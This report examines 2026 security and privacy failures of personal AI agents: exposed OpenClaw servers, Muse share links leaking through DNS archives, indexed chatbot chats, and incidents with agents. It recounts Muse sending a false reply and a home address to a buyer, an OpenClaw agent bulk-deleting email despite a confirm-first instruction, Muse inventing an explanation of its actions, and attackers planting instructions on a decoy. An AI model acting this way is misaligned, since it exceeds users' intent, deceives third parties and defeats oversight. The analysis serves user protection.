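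Modat's most serious finding was that several servers had open folders, separate from the control page, containing identity files for the agent's Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp account. An intruder could use these files to impersonate the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) also cites the security journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March that hundreds of control pages were leaking complete configuration files, including the keys to the owners' other services. These owners were fully exposed, but a count of login pages would not distinguish them from owners protected by a strong token.

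Hunt.io described all 17,500 installations it found as vulnerable to one flaw, CVE-2026-25253. But a page title identifies the program and not the version, so the count includes any installations that their owners had already updated. According to Hunt.io, the flaw let anyone who could reach the program download its stored keys from a backup function that required no login. The US National Vulnerability Database, as summarized by Zheng and colleagues, instead describes an attack through a malicious link. If the owner clicked the link, OpenClaw connected to an address chosen by the attacker and sent its login token there. The database's account is the better guide, and it implies that finding a control page wasn't enough to exploit this flaw.

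Estimates of how many installations in SecurityScorecard's sample were open to remote takeover also conflict. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reports that about 63% appeared to be, which would be about 25,300 of the 40,214. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* gives about 15,200. Applying the 63% to internet addresses instead of installations gives about 18,100, which is closer to BeyondMachines' figure but still higher.

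None of these scans could show whether a stranger had used an agent, but there is evidence that attackers were looking for exposed ones. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried planted instructions, while more skilled ones ignored the AI model and tried to bypass the login or run commands directly. A decoy gives little evidence of how often such attempts succeed against real owners. Owners might not be able to tell whether a stranger has used their agent either. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, notes that OpenClaw by default keeps its logs in a temporary folder, which the computer clears at every restart.

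The share of OpenClaw users affected is also unknown. Scanners can't detect agents that accept connections only from their own machine, and they can miss those behind a protective service such as Cloudflare Tunnel. Developers gave the project more than 250,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within four months, but a star is a bookmark, and many of the developers who left one may never have installed OpenClaw.

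### Who opened OpenClaw to the internet

According to Censys, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, which keeps its control page off the internet. For remote use, its documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that only someone with a login to that computer can open. Owners made the page public by changing this setup, either on their own or by following a guide.

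Cruz's walkthrough of the setup shows how easily this could happen. The user chooses where the agent should accept connections from. "Loopback" means the same computer, and "Tailscale" means devices on the owner's private network. "LAN" (local area network) makes the program listen on every network connection the computer has. That label is roughly accurate for a home computer behind a router, but a rented cloud server usually has a public internet address, so choosing "LAN" there lets anyone try to connect.

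Hunt.io checked 2,500 addresses and found that 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies. It concludes that most owners had deliberately installed OpenClaw on a server rather than accidentally exposing a desktop program. The installations were probably deliberate, but owners may still not have realized that strangers could reach their servers. Cruz adds that many influencers recommended cloud servers even while warning viewers that the agent had no guardrails.

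An owner who chose "LAN" and then opened the control page over an unencrypted connection got an error message. The message recommended using an encrypted connection or a browser on the same computer, but it also named a setting for anyone who "must stay on HTTP" (unencrypted). That setting removed a check on which device was connecting. The owner still needed a token or password, but OpenClaw enforced no minimum strength, and Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a".

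Other owners allowed remote access to the agent through a reverse proxy, a common program that receives outside connections and passes them to software on the same machine. OpenClaw treated these connections as local because they reached it from its own computer. Tenable, a security company, classes this as a flaw in OpenClaw that let outsiders bypass the login. The owners had not chosen to allow access without a password.

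SecurityScorecard's researchers listed default settings among the causes of the exposure, along with convenience and weak access controls. IMDA calls OpenClaw's configuration "permissive by default", and most of its examples concern what the agent can do once it is running. Unless the owner turns on a sandbox, the agent can open every file that the owner's user account can, including the keys and tokens OpenClaw itself stores. In a shared Slack channel, it may take instructions from any participant. These defaults determined how much a stranger could do once an owner had made the control page public.

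The installation screen explicitly warned owners about the risks, and Steinberger wrote that most people without technical skills shouldn't install the program. Cruz believes that many owners clicked through the setup without understanding it. That fits the research on phone permissions, but scans can't confirm it because they don't record what owners read.

Later versions closed some of these routes. Before the program was renamed OpenClaw, an owner could run it with no login. The first release under the new name required a token or password, except from owners whom Tailscale had already identified. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw involving malicious links. By April 27 the developers had released more than 100 updates, according to IMDA, yet a public database listed over 400 vulnerabilities in the program, more than 100 of them at its second-highest severity level.

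In the days after the project became OpenClaw, Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations rise, even though Moltbot was out of date and still allowed a setup with no login. Cruz couldn't explain why people kept installing it.

### Official warnings

IMDA published its guidance on May 14, 2026, after working with Singapore's cybersecurity agency and companies that had tried OpenClaw. It advises against using the program for financial transactions or sensitive personal data and against installing it on a main work or home computer, but doesn't tell people to avoid it altogether. It recommends running OpenClaw on a separate device, with accounts created for the agent, and splitting the work among several agents with narrow roles. It also asks users to test their safeguards, for example by telling the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits before deleting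 anything. More broadly, IMDA says people should accept the risks of a powerful agent deliberately and not because they overlooked a default.

Much of this advice requires skills that the people most at risk don't have. Zheng and colleagues argue that users without technical training often don't recognize the risk, don't know what to do about it, and can't carry out the steps even when someone explains them. Setting up a separate server for an agent, for instance, is the kind of task that led owners to expose their agents.

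Authorities in the Netherlands and China have also warned about OpenClaw. According to Zheng and colleagues, China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT/CC, issued an alert calling its security risks serious. TechRadar reports that Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw's use in offices. Six government bodies, including the Australian and US cybersecurity agencies, have published joint guidance urging care with AI agents in general.

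### How Muse's share links became searchable

OpenClaw's owners had to change a technical setting to expose their agents. Muse's users only had to press "share". Muse then created a web page for the item, and Meta's position was that people with the link could open it. In October 2026 the security company Claroc found more than 6,800 of these links without guessing any. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains how this worked:

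1. When a user shared an item, Muse built a hostname from its title and a random identifier. The hostname is the part of a web address that names the computer to contact. One invented example begins with "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3", followed by a domain that Muse used for shared items.
2. When the recipient opened the link, their browser asked the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, where to find that hostname.
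3. Passive DNS services, which collect such lookups, recorded the hostname. Security teams use these archives to investigate phishing and other attacks.
4. Claroc searched a commercial archive for Muse's domain and got a list of hostnames with their titles and identifiers.
5. Claroc entered the hostnames in an ordinary browser, and the pages opened without a login.

Claroc's researchers had expected this to take real effort, but they wrote, "It took one query." Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reproduces the passage from the news site Ars Technica.

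The identifiers were long enough to resist guessing, but Muse made the mistake of putting them in the hostname. Many services put the secret part of a link in the path, after the hostname. A DNS lookup contains only the hostname, so a passive DNS archive wouldn't have recorded an identifier in the path. Muse also asked search engines and AI crawlers not to visit its shared pages, but such a request doesn't restrict access to a page or stop DNS services from recording its hostname.

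Suppose Marta had used Muse to share a table called "Rent arrears, 14 Mill Lane" with her accountant. The title could have entered the archive as soon as the accountant opened the table. Anyone searching the archive would then have learned from the title alone that a tenant at that address owed rent.

Claroc opened a few hundred pages and found that most were harmless, such as event calendars and quotes from small businesses. In *Meta Muse*, Cornelißen (2026) lists exceptions, including a small-business owner's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, and a to-do list containing a bank's fraud warning and part of an account number. Another page named a company's employees and gave their vacation dates. Claroc also found more than 75 saved copies of Muse pages on a public website-scanning service.

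Claroc reported the problem to Meta on October 8 and published its findings on October 18. Meta suspended sharing on October 20, the day Ars Technica covered the story. A check that day of 40 previously open pages found none still open. By October 23 the feature was back, according to Europa Press' *Meta reactiva la función de compartir contenido de Muse* (2026). Meta gave every item shared before the fix a new address, and old links now show a note telling visitors to ask the sender for the new one. The new addresses protect the pages, but the old titles remain in the DNS archives.

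Meta and Claroc disagree about what was open. Meta says the problem affected only "artifacts", the items Muse makes for a user, and not shared chats. Claroc reports that shared conversations appeared in a browser window with no account signed in. The difference matters because a budget may reveal much less than the conversation that produced it, in which a user might explain why they need to sell their house.

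The 6,800 figure counts hostnames, not sensitive pages or people. It leaves out links that nobody opened or whose lookups the archive didn't record, so users had probably shared more items. Claroc gave no exact number of sensitive pages and didn't contact the people who had shared them. Some may not have minded who saw an event calendar, but it is much less likely that a business owner wanted strangers to read a loan application. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, but it couldn't tell whether anyone else had run the same search. People outside Meta don't know how many people use Muse's share feature, so they can't work out what proportion of those users it exposed.

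### ChatGPT and Claude chats in search results

In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a share link could also tick a box labeled "Make this chat discoverable", which allowed search engines to list the conversation. OpenAI withdrew the option that year after about 4,500 chats turned up in Google.

Unlike Muse's users, these people had made a separate choice that exposed their chats. The label "discoverable" may not have made clear who could find the chat, and someone sending one to a friend could think the friend needed the box ticked to find it. Others surely wanted an audience, since people publish useful or funny chats on purpose. Search results look the same in both cases, so the 4,500 can't be read as a count of mistakes.

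In late July 2026, shared Claude chats also appeared in Google search results. Cornelißen attributes this to links on public web pages. Search engines can follow such links to the chats. The person who shared a chat may have posted the link, but a recipient could also have posted it, which the sender can't control. Muse's links could be exposed without being posted publicly, because a single recipient opening the page in private could cause its address to be archived.

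| Product | What the user chose | What the user could reasonably expect | How a stranger could find the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | A share link and the "discoverable" box | The recipient can open it, and perhaps other people can find it | A Google search |
| Claude, 2026 | A share link | People who receive the link can open it | A Google search, after someone posted the link publicly |
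| Muse, 2026 | A share link | People who receive the link can open it | A DNS archive, after someone opened the link |

The expectations in the table are based on the wording and purpose of each feature, because the counts of exposed pages did not include a survey of users. In all three products, though, anyone who had a page's address could open it. Removing the "discoverable" box or moving Muse's identifiers makes an address harder to find, but a recipient can still forward it.

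Cornelißen therefore recommends logins, expiry dates, or links that the sender can cancel. Requiring named recipients to log in would give the strongest protection, since a leaked address would be useless to anyone else, but sharing would be less convenient because every recipient would need an account. According to Claroc, Muse offered no such choice, so a user who wanted to send a page to one person had to make it public. Cornelißen also suggests telling users, before they share, that anyone with the link can view the page without an account, and showing them whether the title will be part of the address.

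Marta would do better to share the rent table with her accountant through a cloud folder that only the accountant's account can open. If she had shared it by public link and EU privacy law applied to her agency, exposing the tenants' names could be a reportable data breach, and she would have 72 hours after learning of it to notify the regulator.

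## Reported incidents in which agents used access in unexpected ways

Evidence of harm comes mostly from people's own posts and the press coverage that follows, because internet scans rarely show what happened to anyone. Three cases from 2026 are detailed enough to examine what the person had switched on, what they thought it allowed, and what could have changed the outcome. None appears to have involved an attacker.

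### A buyer at the door

Matt Robb, the Toronto man whose home address Muse gave to a buyer, is a content creator who reviews consumer technology. He told Sataua that he went into the Facebook Marketplace sale in late September 2026 "like a guinea pig", hoping to avoid some bargaining.

Constantin (2026) reconstructs the evening from Robb's screenshots in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. A buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 p.m. and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered to try another day. Robb says he heard about this late that night.

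KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story, reports that Robb chose "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers. He assumed Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

Meta's description of Muse made that assumption reasonable. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. It also says that a separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and asks the user when needed. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives also designed Muse to go ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorized, because they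 worried that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex.

Robb's standing rule covered all Marketplace replies, so neither "Yes, it's still available" nor a message with a home address triggered an approval prompt. The table separately lists each thing Muse did under that rule.

| What Muse did | Did the permission cover it? | Did Robb want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the buyer his address | Yes, the reply template contained it | Only after checking with him |
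| Accepted an offer and agreed to a pickup | Apparently, since Muse did both by sending replies | Only after checking with him |
| Told the buyer that Robb was there | It covered sending a reply, but the reply was false | No |
| Suggested a price $100 below his minimum for another item | It covered sending a reply, but the price broke his instruction | No |

At first, nobody outside Meta could tell whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used a permission that Robb didn't know he had given. David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. In *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Sood (2026) argued that Singleton's general statement didn't explain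 Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots didn't prove Muse had overstepped either.

Later reporting favors the second explanation for the address. Robb now says that the "always allow" permission covered it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, Singleton said Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Even if that is true, most of Robb's complaint is still valid, because he objected to what the permission allowed, and permission to send messages doesn't make a false message acceptable. Meta has acknowledged the pricing mistake on the other item. Muse therefore seems to have used a permission that Robb misunderstood, and to have made mistakes while using it.

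Requiring approval for every reply would have prevented the visit, but Robb would then have had to approve each answer to "is this available?", the work he wanted to avoid. A better rule would let Muse answer questions freely but require his approval before it gives an address, accepts a price or agrees to a time. Axios reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period. None of those limits depends on what a message contains.

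Robb could also have protected himself without relying on a setting by leaving his address out of the template. The agent would then have had no address to give away, even if it misjudged a buyer. *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), a post for the security company Malwarebytes, recommends meeting in a public place.

The wording of the permission prompt may also have mattered. A prompt stating that Muse could send his address to buyers and agree to pickups without asking would have described the actual risk. Robb said Meta intends to make the prompt clearer, according to EconoTimes, a minor outlet. However, research on older permission screens suggests that many people wouldn't read the new wording.

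A business could make the same mistake. If Marta let an agent answer inquiries about an empty flat, her template might include the address and the key safe code. With "Always allow replies" turned on, anyone who inquired could then get into the building.

### An instruction to confirm first

After the visit, Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him. Seven months earlier, a similar instruction had failed for Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, who had connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her email.

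Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages in bulk. Slashdot's *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* reproduces her description from Krebs on Security (2026): "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini where the agent was working. Axios describes the loss as files from her Mac, but Yue's post refers to her inbox.

In Yue's case, the instruction to confirm failed because the software left it out when summarizing the agent's earlier work. A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent opens many messages and its record of the task gets too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Developers call this context compaction. Afterward, the model still had the instruction to clean up the inbox but no rule about asking first.

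The agent had behaved well on a small test inbox, but a short task may need no summary, so the instruction stays in view throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that each summary has a 98% chance of keeping the instruction. The instruction would then survive twenty summaries about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). A user who tests the agent on fifty messages would see it ask every time and could still lose mail from an inbox of many thousands.

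Even an instruction that stays in the model's context only influences what the model does next. The model can misread it, for example by not counting moving mail to the trash as "acting", or planted text can override it. An enforced limit is built into the software that runs the tools, which will not carry out a deletion until a person clicks "approve", however many times the model requests it. HackerNoobTips, a security advice site, calls the instruction a "soft prompt" and the enforced limit a "hard gate".

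If the only way to stop an agent from a phone is to send it another chat message, the agent may not follow that instruction either, and it may finish several more steps before reading it. A reliable stop has to end the program or cut off its access to the account. If Yue's agent reached her mailbox through a permission she could revoke from her phone, revoking it might have worked faster than running to the computer.

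An email connection without permission to delete would have prevented the deletions. So would requiring approval only for deletions, which would have let the agent read and sort without interruption. Anthropic offers this kind of control for Claude, so a user can let it read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. However, such a setting is only as reliable as the software that enforces it, as Michael and Roesner found with Claude's "Needs approval" label for drafts.

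Yue knew more about AI safety than nearly any other user, and she asked for exactly the right safeguard, but she typed it in the chat when it needed to be a setting. This mistake is easy to make because users type an agent's task and its limits into the same box and get an equally agreeable reply to both. A product could help by recognizing rules such as "always ask before deleting" and offering to turn them into settings. Without that, Robb can't tell from Muse's reply whether his new rule about pickups is any firmer than Yue's was.

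### Messages that Muse may not have read

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* reports that Muse read the private messages of Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, without explicit permission. Meta denied that Muse had done so without Aten's consent.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Manton Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. The code tried to open the database where the Messages app keeps conversations. macOS blocked it because an app needs a permission called Full Disk Access to read that file. Reece then tried to reach the file indirectly, by having his app control another program that might already have the permission. That brought up a separate system prompt, which he thought Aten would have noticed.

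Reece concluded that Muse probably doesn't read people's messages without permission. His test is good evidence that an ordinary app can't open the database secretly, but it can't show how Aten's Mac was set up. Aten might have granted Full Disk Access earlier for another purpose. Because the permission's name refers only to a disk, a user who grants it so that an agent can organize documents may not realize that it includes years of private conversations. Reece also tested only two routes, so Muse may have seen the messages some other way.

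If Aten had granted the access, his case resembles Robb's, since both would have allowed a broad class of actions with a narrow use in mind. If he hadn't, Muse either reached the database another way or never read it. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, such as a clearer permission, a fix to the software or better records.

Muse's own explanation made the case harder to resolve. It first wrote that it had read Aten's notifications, but Reece believes it made this up. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer that may not match what the software did. For the same reason, Muse's apology in Robb's case, in which it wrote that the false reply "is on me", doesn't establish fault. The times Muse gave for the visit are more trustworthy because other evidence supports them. EconoTimes reports that *The Guardian* reviewed messages from the exchange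 and found that the buyer waited about 20 minutes, close to the 23 minutes in Muse's account.

A record of tool calls would be better evidence than any explanation. Meta says Muse shows people a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do. That trail could show whether Muse opened a file of messages, if it records the file and not just a label such as "checked context". Reece wrote that it was very hard to go back and work out what had gone wrong.

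### Who should answer for the result

Robb, the user, typed in his own address, chose "always allow", and was the only person who knew he would be out that evening. Many sellers don't mind buyers coming to the door, and no vendor can know whether a particular seller does. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to handing someone your keys and a to-do list, and says the risk depends on which keys you hand over. Arntz advises people to treat an agent's setup screen as a security review and check every connected account, what the agent can do in it, and who will receive the results.

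That is good advice for anyone about to connect an account, but a weak basis for blame. Unlike a security reviewer, who knows what a system does, Robb had to guess what "always allow" included. Robb reviews technology for a living and Yue works on AI safety, so their mistakes probably didn't come from a lack of skill. These two cases can't show that expertise never helps, because experts who avoided trouble had nothing to post about.

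The argument for holding the user responsible is stronger in Yue's case than in Robb's. She gave an experimental open-source program the power to delete real mail, and no company had promised her that the program would check with her before taking sensitive actions. Krebs on Security said it was fine for readers to feel a little schadenfreude about it.

**The vendor.** Meta wrote the label and decided which actions "always allow" would cover. It knew that replies could include the template's address, which Robb apparently didn't know. Changing the prompt would protect every later seller, while Robb's caution could protect only Robb. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says the leading companies rushed personal agents to market without sufficient security, though he also advises people to limit what they share. TechRadar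 titled its article on Muse's launch in Britain *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*, which is a demand on vendors.

Meta's answer is that more prompts don't necessarily make people safer, and experiments and usage data on approval fatigue support that. This is a reason to ask less often about harmless replies, but it doesn't justify treating an address or an appointment as equally harmless. Meta's other protections wouldn't have helped Robb either. Muse runs on a separate virtual computer for each user, can't see passwords, and will later offer encryption that shuts out even Meta. Those measures protect data from outsiders and from the company, but in Robb's case the agent itself sent the data in a message it was allowed to send.

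Meta's default settings also benefit Meta, which can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they opt out. Users who trust the company to choose settings in their interest may wrongly assume that it has a duty to do so.

Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* proposes creating a "duty of loyalty" that would require providers to operate agents in the user's best interests. It finds a legal basis for agents in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that most US states have adopted. Robb lives in Canada, so the act wouldn't govern his sale, but his case shows what such a duty would change. Meta reviewed whether Muse had stayed within its privacy controls. Under a duty of loyalty, it would also matter whether inviting a stranger to an empty home served the seller. Courts or regulators would still have to decide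 how many honest mistakes a loyal provider may make.

When the buyer proposed to come over, Muse had details that were unavailable to Robb during setup and to Meta's designers when they wrote the prompt. A particular person wanted to visit on a particular evening, and Muse had no confirmation that Robb would be there. Asking Robb would have settled the matter. He expected Muse to ask regardless of his settings, and developers call for similar restraint in their written guidance for models. Sood would go further and not let an agent arrange an in-person pickup at all.

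This is a strong argument about how Muse should have behaved, but a model can't pay compensation, lose a license or refund a buyer's fuel, so a person or company has to be responsible for it. For Muse that is Meta, which built both the model and the product. With OpenClaw, one group maintains the program and another company may supply the model, so a user with a deleted inbox might have to work out which of them failed. In Yue's case, the summary dropped the instruction, so the model can hardly be blamed for not following it.

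One view is that each party is responsible for what it controls. The Frontier Model Forum says that each party has access to different layers of an agent's security, and that guidance should match the layers each one controls. It also acknowledges that users differ in skill and tolerance for risk. On this view, Robb is responsible for putting his home address in the template, and Meta is responsible for the prompt, the scope of the permission and the false reply.

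Dividing responsibility this way is fairer than giving it all to one party, but it can leave no one responsible for a bad result. In Robb's case, the user gave permission and the controls worked as designed, yet a stranger came to an empty home. Someone has to be responsible for how the layers fit together, and only the vendor sees all of them. That is a good reason to give the vendor most of the responsibility for a product sold as needing no technical experience. The reason is weaker for a free program whose installation screen warns people about the risks.

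Apple, as the maker of the Mac's operating system, can also limit what agents access. KSL reports that Apple plans new controls for the Mac because agents can reach mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. If Aten's messages were exposed through Full Disk Access, Apple could do more than Meta to narrow that permission, and the change would apply to every agent.

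None of these arguments deals much with people who never chose the agent. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, the buyer drove half an hour for a keyboard he didn't get. He hadn't accepted anything on Muse's setup screen, and no setting of his own could have helped him. Fortune (2026) discusses a larger case, in which Sammy Azdoufal obtained access to about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners without the other owners' agreement. The article uses the case to warn about agents controlling home devices across whole neighborhoods and about how hard it is to limit access to what a task needs.

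### How common such incidents are

Nobody can work out from these cases how often such incidents happen. Arntz cites a report that people downloaded Muse 3 million times in its first week. If one in a million of those users had an experience like Robb's, there would be three such people, and if one in 10,000 did, there would be 300. One famous story is consistent with either rate. Many of these users also never used Muse to sell anything, so the rate could be far higher among Marketplace sellers than among all users.

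The reported cases overrepresent public figures as well as striking failures. Robb makes videos, Aten writes a column, and Yue's job made her story newsworthy. If Marta's agent gave a tenant's phone number to the wrong plumber, she might not find out, and if she did, she would probably apologize to the tenant and tell nobody else.

Singleton's first reply to Robb shows that Meta had already investigated similar reports, although Muse had been out for less than three weeks. He didn't say how many, but he said the earlier users turned out to have given instructions and permission. Meta reached a similar conclusion about Robb, yet his case revealed a problem with the permission, so some of the earlier users may also have agreed to something they didn't understand.

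Meta could produce a much better estimate from its own records. It could count the automatic replies that contained a seller's address, then ask a random sample of those sellers whether they knew Muse would send it.
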